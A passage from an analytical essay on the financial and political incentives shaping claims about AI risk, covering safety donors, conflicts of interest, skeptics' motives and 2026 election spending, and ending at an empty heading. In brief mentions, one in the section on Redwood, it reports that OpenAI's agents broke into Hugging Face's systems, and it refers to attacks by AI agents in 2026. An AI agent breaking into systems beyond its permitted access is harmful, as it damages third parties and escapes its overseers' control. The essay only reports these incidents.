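The 20 percent figure is a guess, but costs of about that size are plausible, and they are more than most companies would spend on publicity. The share sale had also closed 11 days before Amodei announced the delay, so he can't have been trying to win over those investors. A cynic could answer that he waited until their money had arrived. Karpf had made the related point in September that Amodei was not worried enough to put off going public.

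The six-week delay is small in safety terms because research continues while the training run waits. The AI Futures Project estimates its effect at two to three days, which Lifland (2026) considers probably slightly too low in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Because research continues, Anthropic also gives up little of its technical lead, so the delay is weaker evidence of sacrifice than its length suggests.

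The waiting period has a larger effect. If Anthropic kept the wait at 14 days throughout, the same forecasters expect it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of office work by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are limited because a lab can keep working with its previous model, which is only slightly worse. In his first essay, Amodei had written of gaining "even an extra year or two".

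Critics draw opposite conclusions from such numbers. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, had already called Amodei's solutions "relatively toothless" and saw no real sign that Anthropic was holding back its models. He treats so little restraint as a reason to doubt Anthropic's description of the danger. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, accepts that description but thinks Anthropic does too little in response. He compares the industry to a car doing 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks the 14-day promise slows it to about 85, when he wants it to stop. Competition could also explain why the promised delay is so small. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that, apart from accepting embedded evaluators, Anthropic will not pace the frontier alone.

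### Were the labs' leaders worried before they had labs?

Alexander thinks all three accusations are clearly false. He argues that experts outside the big companies are just as worried, that the labs' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be very stupid.

Nolan supports the first argument with a survey of AI researchers, most of them academics, and the views of two scientists who share credit for deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI and put the chance that it would destroy humanity at 10 to 50 percent. Yoshua Bengio turned to activism the same year. Nolan gives Amodei's estimate as 10 to 25 percent, which is no higher than Hinton's. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI, says about 80 percent. If lab leaders were inflating the danger, we would expect their estimates to be higher than those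 of people with nothing to sell.

This is strong evidence that the labs didn't invent the danger, but it is a weaker baseline for what an unbiased person would think. Hinton worked for Google until he began his campaign, and people who leave a lab because they are worried will be more worried than those who stay. Academics are not fully separate from the industry either, if the experts who named academic capture were right. Agreement about the danger also doesn't show that the labs' preferred rules are the best response.

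The argument from history is the most convincing. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in technology, Amodei had a long recorded discussion about the risk of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn of it. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race and hoped to get AI organizations to cooperate. He also hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of labs that would eventually work with an international body. The 2026 proposals are recognizably a version of Hedley's idea.

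Amodei is unlikely to have made up the danger in 2013 to sell shares in 2026. But his early statements don't show whether his judgment has stayed sound or whether he began sincerely and was later influenced by his company's interests, because they are equally likely in either case. Money could also have changed his view of the remedy without changing his view of the danger. In 2013 he had no company whose success could seem necessary for safety. He now believes that Anthropic can pull its rivals toward better practices, and that this works better if Anthropic is the leading company. He may be right, but this is also the most profitable conclusion available to him.

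Founders are also self-selected. People who think AI is unimportant have little reason to start a frontier lab, and people who think building it is too dangerous will refuse to. Those who remain tend to believe that AI is extremely powerful and dangerous, and that they can be trusted to build it. Their warnings can be sincere, but because founders are selected for these beliefs, their agreement with one another is weaker evidence than agreement among independent observers would be.

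Events in 2026 give some support to the claim that exaggerating danger would be bad strategy. In June, according to Parekh, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. Anthropic's prospectus lists nationalization among its political risks. When a lab tells such a government that the lab's own products threaten humanity, it invites more intervention, and in September it had little prospect of favorable rules in return, since Trump was calling the risk a "HOAX". But the Associated Press reported that the labs were pursuing political goals ahead of the November elections, so they may have been seeking favorable rules from the next Congress. Companies also sometimes choose bad strategies. And incentives can influence executives without any strategy, if those who sincerely fear AI find it easiest to support the safety rules that their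 own company already follows.

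## What incentives act on organizations that warn about AI?

Many people outside the labs who worry about AI work for safety organizations. These organizations need donors, and some of the largest donors have invested in a frontier lab or work for one. This weakens one defense of the labs' sincerity, which is that people with nothing to sell are worried about AI too.

### Who pays for the warnings

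Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gives more to AI safety than any other foundation. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that the organization directed over $1 billion in 2025, including over $200 million from other donors. Good Ventures therefore supplied roughly 80 percent. The total covers all of Coefficient's causes, including global health and farm animal welfare. Its grants for technical AI safety research rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025.

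In January 2025 Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, estimated that Good Ventures provided more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety. Many organizations, he added, got about 80 percent of their budget from it. A group with 20 employees that lost such a donor could keep about four of them. Coefficient has itself admitted to holding "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and asked other donors to correct its blind spots, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*

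Few people decide which AI safety grants get funded. In late 2025, three grant investigators handled Coefficient's technical AI safety grants, or about $47 million per investigator. Julian Hazell, who works at Coefficient, guessed that only 30 to 60 people in the world seriously evaluate AI safety grants.

| Source of money | Where it came from | Some amounts | Link to a frontier lab |
|---|---|---|---|
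| Coefficient Giving | Mostly a Facebook fortune, through Good Ventures | Over $140 million for technical AI safety in 2025 | Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and a co-founder of Coefficient works there |
| Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Skype, where Tallinn was a founding engineer, and later investments | $100,000 to $1 million to the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI | Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round |
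| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy people whom it advises | Six staff working on AI grants in November 2025 | Anthropic employees may give through it |
| Future of Life Institute | A $665 million gift from Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum | $100,000 to $1 million to the Tarbell Center | Tallinn is a co-founder |
| Anthropic's founders and staff | Anthropic shares | The seven founders have pledged 80 percent of their wealth | They work there |

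Labs also give money directly. Anthropic promised $200 million in June 2026 to help workers displaced by AI, beginning with research on the problem, according to Fortune (2026). A critic quoted in the story wanted governments to do such research instead of leaving it to the companies.

Many of these donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, explains that many of its followers went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they thought AI could be enormously useful and enormously harmful. The donors, the charities and the labs all recruit from the movement, so they would often agree about AI even if no money passed between them.

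### Shares and family ties

Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Anyone who kept shares from that round until the company listed in November 2026 would have made a very large profit. Giving the shares to a foundation would stop the investor from spending that profit on himself, but the foundation would still have more to give away when Anthropic did well.

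The personal ties are closer than the financial ones. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and used to share a home with her brother Dario. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reports that Karnofsky joined the company in January 2025 to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy. He sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. Public descriptions of Coefficient's board still list him as one of five directors.

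Karnofsky led the February 2026 revision of Anthropic's safety rules. Safety organizations then commented on those rules, and some of them depend on the foundation he co-founded. This is a severe conflict of interest by the National Academies' criteria, which include how long and how close a relationship has been, but it does not show that anyone softened a comment.

### Reasons to exaggerate

A group that exists to warn of catastrophe has a lot to lose by concluding that catastrophe is very unlikely. Its donors might leave, and its founders would have to accept that they had spent years on a minor problem. Some organizations do survive losing their original cause. The American charity now called the March of Dimes began as a campaign against polio and turned to birth defects after the vaccine succeeded. But it could tell donors that it had solved its problem, which is easier than telling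 them the problem was never serious.

The pressure to exaggerate also depends on how donors think. Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that Coefficient first funded AI safety because it saw "a low probability, but a really big outcome". If there is a 1 percent chance that AI kills all 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths is

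0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million

A 0.1 percent chance that AI kills all 8 billion people amounts to 8 million expected deaths, while malaria kills about 600,000 people a year. A donor who reasons this way might keep giving even if a research group lowered its estimate of the risk from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, so a group with such donors has little need to exaggerate. But it would also lose little money if its estimate were a hundred times too high, so its donors give it only a weak incentive to find the mistake.

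Campaign groups that rely on public attention probably have a stronger incentive, because an alarming number is more likely to make the news. Coefficient should have a weaker one, because it could move its AI money to malaria or animal welfare. It has dropped causes before, including immigration policy in 2022. Most of its grantees can't switch so easily.

### Reasons to go easy on a lab

Other incentives could make the same organizations more lenient, at least toward Anthropic. In a post that Transformer quotes, Karnofsky wrote that nonprofits of the sort that might review Anthropic's safety claims could get much of their donated money from the company's own staff. Anthropic's policy requires these reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, but a reviewer who owns no shares may still hope for a donation from a shareholder.

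Suppose a nonprofit has a budget of $10 million, of which $6 million comes from Anthropic employees, and it publishes a report that lowers Anthropic's share price by 5 percent. The nonprofit would lose $300,000 if those donations fell in proportion to the share price, but $2 million if a third of the donors took offense and stopped giving. It depends far more on the donors' goodwill than on the share price, and a rule against owning shares would not make it less dependent on that goodwill.

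Safety organizations differ in what money they accept. METR refuses donations from AI companies and their executives, while Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large labs. For three others, including the Center for AI Safety, the publication Transformer found no published policy on donations from lab employees.

Job prospects give safety researchers another reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees, three of them recruiters, registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. A young researcher at a safety organization may therefore be criticizing a future employer, which would probably pay her much more.

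Even people who have made the move disagree about how large this effect is. Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in 2025, and readers of the online forum LessWrong asked why he was comfortable taking shares in a company whose models he might have to call unsafe. He replied that the conflict was real, but that he would accept the shares for now, partly to donate and partly for his own freedom and security, and might give them up later. Another Anthropic employee thought his own shares hardly affected his judgment, and that his friends, colleagues and choice of city affected it much more.

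He may be right about his friends, but people often underestimate their own bias, as the buyers' agents did in Moore and colleagues' experiment. A better argument was that he already wanted Anthropic to succeed because of the much larger sums his colleagues planned to give away, so giving up his own shares would change little. Pledging shares to charity therefore doesn't remove a conflict of interest, since a person who wants to fund malaria nets still wants the share price to rise.

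An organization can face pressure both to exaggerate AI's dangers and to soften its criticism of AI companies. For example, it could describe AI in general as terrifying and Anthropic as the responsible company, which would suit a donor who works at Anthropic. Someone with no stake might also reach this view after comparing the labs' safety policies and finding Anthropic's the strictest.

### Forty billion dollars a year

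In September 2026 Berger told Smith that if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public, American philanthropy might grow by about $40 billion a year. The increase would be four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends, though less than a tenth of all American giving.

The figure comes from Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*. She valued Anthropic at $900 billion, assumed that its seven founders owned 13 percent of it and would give away 80 percent of that, and got about $90 billion. She added about $60 billion from other employees. The rest of her total of $370 billion, about $220 billion, is mainly the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI. She then assumed that the donors would spend a tenth of it each year:

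$370 billion × 0.10 = $37 billion

The founders' part has grown since then. At the $1.5 trillion valuation of Anthropic's November share sale, the same assumptions give

$1,500 billion × 0.13 × 0.80 = $156 billion

Spending is harder to predict. The political theorist Rob Reich points out in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* that wealthy Americans have usually given away only 1 to 1.5 percent a year. At 1.5 percent, $370 billion would yield about $5.6 billion. In the same discussion, Berger thought 10 percent was reasonable but warned that the range of possible outcomes was very wide. Coefficient helps to fund Asterisk, the magazine that published the discussion.

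Most of this money will probably go to other causes, but 2 percent of $37 billion would give safety organizations $740 million a year, about five times what Coefficient spent on technical AI safety research in 2025.

Berger had reason to welcome that growth, because he thinks Redwood Research's safety work would not exist without philanthropy. Redwood received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI asked Redwood to help analyze the breach. Berger said that governments move more slowly than philanthropy, and he said of companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, drew a more worrying conclusion from the same interview, that scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming "a derivative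 of frontier AI valuations".

If Stan is right, safety organizations could lose much of their income just when AI companies are in trouble and most tempted to cut corners. In 2022, many nonprofits linked to effective altruism similarly lost grants promised by the charitable fund of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, when the exchange collapsed. Berger says Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and he expects well under half of the new money to be given on the advice of organizations like his.

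More donors would also make the field less dependent on one couple's judgment. But if most of the new donors hold shares in the same company, safety organizations will instead depend on people with the same financial interest. Money from the OpenAI Foundation might offset any favoritism toward Anthropic, just as opposing funders roughly balanced each other in the example of the five researchers. It would not offset the donors' shared interest, because both groups would lose if governments stopped the training of frontier models.

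### The Tarbell dispute

Some critics argue that the same donors pay for the research on AI risk, the advocacy based on it and the journalism that reports it. The dispute centers on the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays the salaries of early-career reporters while they work in established newsrooms. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute among the center's funders.

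In October 2025, a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had used legal threats against nonprofits that criticized it, including the Future of Life Institute. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter, but did not object to the reporting itself. NBC then added a note disclosing the connection, which was reasonable because readers would want to know that a group described in the story as a victim also helps fund the reporter's salary. But the complaint did not show that anything in the story was false.

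Around the same time, the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed stories by the 2025 fellows, who numbered 16, up from 7 the year before. Safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. The fellows also wrote about deepfakes, cheating, chatbots that might encourage self-harm, and the energy that data centers use, all of which most technology reporters cover. A handful of their stories were about beneficial uses of AI. The review didn't compare the fellows with colleagues who have no Tarbell money, so it can't show that the funding changed the coverage.

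Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, told Tani that the center "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles", and that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings. Naina Bajekal of Coefficient said that her organization had no part in coverage decisions. Tani found that fellows had written stories critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI, but he still thought editors should hesitate to take reporters from a funder with a point of view.

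Stephen Downes, a Canadian blogger, thinks these assurances miss the point because Tarbell had already exercised its influence when it chose the fellows. This selection effect is the strongest version of the charge. Tarbell says it picks applicants for their journalism and understanding of AI, whatever their ideology. Even if it does, people who want to spend a year writing about AI on an AI safety donor's money may be more worried about AI than the average reporter. A study could test this by removing the bylines from stories by fellows and by other reporters at the same outlets, then asking readers to rate how alarming each story is.

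In September 2026, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) repeated the accusation, describing the donors as allies of Anthropic. Moskovitz and Tallinn did invest in the company. But Tarbell refuses money from frontier labs and their employees, according to Transformer, which Tarbell publishes.

The critics are right that the funding overlaps. Coefficient has funded Redwood's research, Tarbell's fellows and Transformer. It also paid for much of the Horizon Institute, which places AI specialists in congressional offices and which Politico described in 2023 as "effectively created" by Open Philanthropy. This overlap affects how much weight a reader should give to agreement among these groups. Suppose three independent warnings each tripled the odds of danger. Together they would multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. If a single donor had picked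 all three groups because they were already worried, the second and third warnings would add very little, and the three together might multiply the odds by only slightly more than 3. The overlap doesn't weaken each group's own evidence, but treating the groups as independent overstates their combined evidence.

### Has the money changed anyone's judgment?

A convincing study would compare organizations that barely won a grant with organizations that barely missed one, and check whether their risk estimates diverged afterward. Because the two groups would have been similar beforehand, selection would be unlikely to explain a later gap. Without such a study, the evidence consists of individual cases, many of which fit more than one explanation.

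Some evidence counts against a strong pressure to exaggerate AI risk. In 2023 Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its views on AI. One first prize went to an essay that used interest rates to argue that financial markets did not expect transformative AI soon, and a second prize went to "Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default". The prizes were small compared with its grants to people worried about AI, but a funder that wanted only alarming conclusions would probably not have paid for these essays.

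Safety organizations have also made estimates that were too low or revised them to be less alarming. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood underestimated how much AI would speed up AI research in 2026. The Guardian reported in January 2026 that the AI Futures Project, famous for a scenario set in 2027, had pushed back its date for AI that can fully take over coding to the early 2030s. The project has since moved its dates both earlier and later. These forecasts were about speed, though, and someone can expect AI to arrive later without thinking it less dangerous.

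The clearest accusation of leniency comes from Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. According to Transformer, she has said that Coefficient refused to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient might also have turned her down because it disagreed with her aims or doubted that protests work. As a rejected applicant, she is poorly placed to know why, and the refusal alone is not evidence that Coefficient's staff judged Anthropic less dangerous than they otherwise would have.

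Good Ventures' funding choices are similarly ambiguous. Todd reported in 2025 that it had stopped funding several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether digital minds could be conscious, and organizations linked to the rationalist community, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is among the most alarmed groups in the field, so dropping it is hard to reconcile with a funder that simply rewards high estimates of risk. It could fit a funder that protects AI labs, because MIRI wants the labs to stop. A wish to avoid controversy might explain all of these cuts.

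Some people with close ties to these donors have criticized Anthropic anyway. Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy when Karnofsky ran it. In November 2026, when she was at METR, she concluded that Anthropic had crossed the warning threshold in the policy he now works on. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, yet in 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's call to pause training of the most powerful models for at least six months, even though a pause could have cost him a great deal of money.

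Transformer is another example. In its article on the Anthropic donations, it warned of groupthink among the organizations that monitor the company and named its own main funder as part of the problem. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* says that funders have no say in its coverage, and this article at least is consistent with that. These critics may be unusual, however. Grantees who kept quiet to please a donor would leave no public record of it, so these examples can't show how many did.

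Donations from Anthropic's new wealth will allow a better test. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum predicted in 2026 that if the new money captures the field, it will make up more than 40 percent of the funding for AI safety nonprofits within five years. The contributor also predicted that, in that case, organizations that recommend binding limits on frontier labs will grow more slowly than the rest. The second prediction is more useful because it concerns which views get funded. But slower growth would show only a selection effect. To find out whether the money had changed anyone's mind, researchers would need to record what people at these organizations believe now, before most of the donations arrive.

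## What incentives act on people who say the risks are overblown?

If donors can influence the people who warn about AI, AI companies and their investors can influence the people who dismiss the warnings. But skeptics have less in common than safety organizations do. A venture capitalist may think AI is powerful and safe, while a critic of the industry may think it is unreliable and already hurting people. Both think fears of catastrophe are overblown, but they have different reasons and different sources of income.

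### Investors, chipmakers and rival companies

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in a 2023 essay that AI is code that people build and control, and that it doesn't want to kill anyone. Investors like him also argue that safety rules do too much harm. In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) summarizes their view as holding that AI will bring abundance, and that regulation protects established companies and helps China. If AI could cure diseases, for instance, a year's delay would mean more deaths. This argument can hold even if AI poses some danger, as long as the rules would do more harm.

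Andreessen's point about AI's wishes looks weak after the attacks by AI agents in 2026. Software can do damage whether or not it wants anything. The argument about costs is harder to dismiss, but it depends on how likely a disaster is, and investors have little reason to study that closely. Suppose a fund puts $100 million into a startup whose product has a 5 percent chance of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected damage is

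0.05 × $10 billion = $500 million

but the fund can lose only what it invested, so its own expected loss is $5 million, or 1 percent of the total. Venture funds also own parts of many small companies, which suffer most from rules with high fixed costs. That gives them a motive to oppose such rules, though it also means they know better than most people what the rules would cost.

Chipmakers argue that selling chips to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. This may be true, but Nvidia has a financial interest in the argument because export controls reduce its sales. It would also lose orders if AI labs slowed down.

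Among people at rival AI companies, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, has one of the most developed arguments. He thinks that language models are a poor route to human-level intelligence because they understand the physical world badly, and that engineers will be able to give later systems objectives that keep them under control. The speedup in AI research that METR measured at Anthropic counts against the first claim but not the second. LeCun has since started a company to develop an alternative to language models, so he would profit if investors agreed with him.

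Rivalry doesn't always make executives skeptical. Legum reports that Elon Musk, whose company competes with Anthropic and OpenAI, said of their employees' warnings that "we should believe them". A company that is behind might welcome a slowdown by the leaders. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that OpenAI's Jason Kwon and the White House adviser David Sacks both questioned the motives of safety advocates in October 2025. Some of those advocates had targeted OpenAI, which gave Kwon a reason to doubt them but doesn't show that he was wrong.

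### Academics and critics of present harms

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made probably the best-known academic case that the risks are overblown in a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish what AI can do from how people use it, and argue that hospitals, courts and companies adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes could do serious harm, which gives society time to adapt. This argument can hold even if AI's abilities improve rapidly. It is weakest where nobody has to approve the use of AI, as in a cyberattack, or where a lab uses its own models to build better ones.

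Academics can gain from showing that a celebrated result is smaller than it looks, since doing so takes skill. Someone who predicts a catastrophe that doesn't happen may also look gullible. University researchers who can't afford to train the largest models have some reason to hope those models matter less than the labs say. But alarming papers get attention too, and it is hard to say which incentive is stronger.

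Critics who focus on present harms don't usually say AI is safe. The AI Now Institute argues that talk of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities, makes one future seem inevitable and so helps the companies that claim to be building it. It also argues that the industry uses competition with China to win government support and avoid scrutiny. Meanwhile, employers, banks and immigration authorities use AI on people who can't refuse it. The best reason to put these harms first is that we have more than a decade of evidence about them, while the evidence about extinction risk is mostly indirect.

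Foundations pay for this work as well. In October 2025, ten funders, including the MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network, announced Humanity AI, a plan to spend $500 million over five years on making AI serve people. That is $100 million a year, while Coefficient Giving spent more than $140 million on technical AI safety research in 2025. A researcher whose grants are for studying biased hiring software would have to find new donors if she decided that extinction was the more urgent problem. Researchers on current harms and researchers on extinction risk also compete for the attention of the same officials and reporters, so each group gains if the other's subject seems less pressing.

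Income from books and media could make it harder for people to change their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI Snake Oil* in 2024, and the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna published *The AI Con* in 2025. Readers that year also bought *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue the opposite. If a skeptic's newsletter had 3,000 subscribers paying $80 a year, it would bring in $240,000 a year. If he became worried about AI and half of them left, he would lose $120,000 a year. He may never consciously weigh his views against his income, but he will notice which columns bring in subscribers.

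People can be too dismissive even when they receive no money from the industry. In 2025 the AI Now Institute wrote about AI, "No profit-making use cases exist yet, or are even on the horizon". Anthropic alone took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue isn't profit, but the institute clearly underestimated how much customers would pay. Industry money is an unlikely explanation, because the institute wants to curb the industry's power. This kind of criticism hasn't always been good for a career either. Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, though Google said she had resigned.

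### Governments and the race with China

Officials who resist strict rules can make a serious argument about China. If the United States slows down alone, an authoritarian government might end up with the most capable AI, which would be a danger in itself. Someone who believes this doesn't have to think that the risk of catastrophe is low. In the formula for when to declare danger, t = F/(F + M), competition with China raises F, the cost of a false alarm. If a missed hazard is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 percent. If competition makes false alarms ten times as costly, it becomes

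10 / (10 + 99) ≈ 9 percent

An official who puts the probability of disaster at 5 percent would act at the lower threshold but not at the higher one, even though her estimate is the same.

Governments also want growth. The Council on Foreign Relations calls AI the driving force behind the American economy, and notes that the White House's national framework of March 2026 focused on overriding state rules. But only 26 percent of voters felt positive about AI, while 46 percent felt negative, so politicians seeking reelection also have a reason to take the fears seriously. A policy of overriding state rules is weak evidence that officials think AI is safe. President Trump called the fears a "HOAX", which is much better evidence of what he says he believes, but doesn't show his reasons.

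### Political money on both sides

Most of the election money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. The largest on the industry's side, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 to support light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws. Its case for the rulebook is reasonable, since state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and a small company would struggle to follow dozens of different laws. People can support a national rulebook without thinking the risks are overblown, and both sides favor some safeguards, such as protections for children online.

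Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). Gizmodo's *There’s an AI Industry Civil War Brewing in D.C* also lists Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the AI search company Perplexity among the group's backers. In late 2025, the group's advocacy arm, Build American AI, announced a $10 million campaign for federal rules that would override stricter state ones.

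The main network on the other side, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, in February 2026 and promised another $20 million in July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026). Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections, and that Dario Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million. The restriction only partly limits Anthropic's effect on elections, because a group that gets money for public education can use more of its other donations for campaigning.

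Some of Public First's allies have quite different worries. Gage describes two of them as populists: Guardrails Alliance, which draws on AI workers and teachers' unions, and Tomorrow Together, which is led partly by a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign. Both groups object mainly to who controls AI.

| Measure | Industry side | Side that wants stronger rules |
|---|---|---|
| Direct spending on candidates' races by November 6, 2026 | $27.9 million | $44.4 million |
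| Spending on Alex Bores's New York primary | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |
| Large known gifts | $25 million each from Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans | $40 million from Anthropic, not for use on elections |
| Groups that don't have to name their donors | Build American AI, Innovation Council Action | Public First Action |

The top row uses Gage's approximate figures, which come from a tracker that Transformer built from federal filings. By this count, the side that wants stronger rules spent about 60 percent more on candidates. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, put Leading the Future's spending at $28.4 million by mid-October, already slightly more than Gage's total for the whole industry side. The writer Molly White, who runs a separate tracker, found $79 million of AI spending in all.

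Fundraising announcements give a very different impression. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that Leading the Future and its affiliates claimed to have raised over $140 million. But the group's direct spending on races and the money it had left in November add up to only about $50 million. Some of the rest presumably went to staff, general advertising and affiliated groups, and some may have been pledges. Comparing the $140 million with Public First's spending would therefore badly overstate the industry's advantage in these elections.

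### The November 2026 midterms

The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary in which Leading the Future opposed Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, a New York AI safety law. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, but *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. Lasher later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

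In November, Democrats swept the elections. Two committees linked to Leading the Future had spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Republicans whom the network had supported also lost House races in Montana and North Carolina. The Democrats whom Public First supported won, but most of its Republicans lost. Between them, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed ten candidates in the general election, all of whom lost.

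These results are weak evidence of whose spending affected the outcomes. Gage names 12 candidates whom Leading the Future or Public First supported in competitive races between the parties. All the Democrats won, and all the Republicans lost except Pete Ricketts in Nebraska. Party therefore predicted 11 of the 12 results, regardless of which side of the AI dispute supported the candidate. In one Florida race, a Democrat supported by Leading the Future beat a Republican supported by Public First.

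In one poll, 56 percent of voters rated AI and data centers as at least a major influence on their choice, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, note that more people named other issues, such as the cost of living. Although they work for a safety organization, they thought it unclear how much AI had affected the congressional elections. Voters also opposed data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, but people can oppose a data center over their electricity bills without fearing an AI takeover.

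Election money can influence politicians' statements without changing their minds, because those who see what happened to Bores may keep quiet. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, makes this point about the cryptocurrency industry, whose power in Congress depends largely on lawmakers' fear of it. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects lawmakers to be less afraid of the AI industry's political committees after the committees' losses. If so, more lawmakers may say in 2027 that AI is dangerous, including some who may already think so.

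### Model Republic's analysis of the backlash

The attacks on safety advocates in September 2026 also took place on social media. Johnston published his analysis of them in Model Republic, an outlet of The Midas Project, which campaigns for AI accountability and has its own funders. OpenAI subpoenaed the group in 2025, so he may also have a grievance.

He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect over 10,000 posts on X and identify dozens of accounts that promoted the backlash. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticizing METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. All nine became much more common immediately after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

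The accounts with ties to the industry or the White House included Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz, the podcast *All-In* and Innovation Council Action, a political group linked to Sacks. Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, who have no known industry ties, posted heavily, and Jim Stewartson attacked the fears from the left.

This is good evidence that people with a stake in AI were prominent in the backlash. It can't show what share of skeptics have such ties, because Johnston looked for accounts that were pushing the attacks, and vocal accounts are more likely to belong to organizations. The timing doesn't show coordination either, because Coxon's posts had 173 million views and people acting independently would also have reacted at once. Zeff's report shows that similar accusations were circulating almost a year earlier.

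The nine criticisms also differ in quality. Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere and prefers liability to new testing rules. By contrast, Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) criticizes METR because its chief executive has supported open borders and because it works with RAND, a research organization that gets more than half its funding from the federal government. Neither fact reveals an error in METR's measurements. The foundation's claim that safety experts want to oversee the industry is stronger, since METR could gain work and influence if the law required labs to admit outside evaluators.

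### Undisclosed influencers

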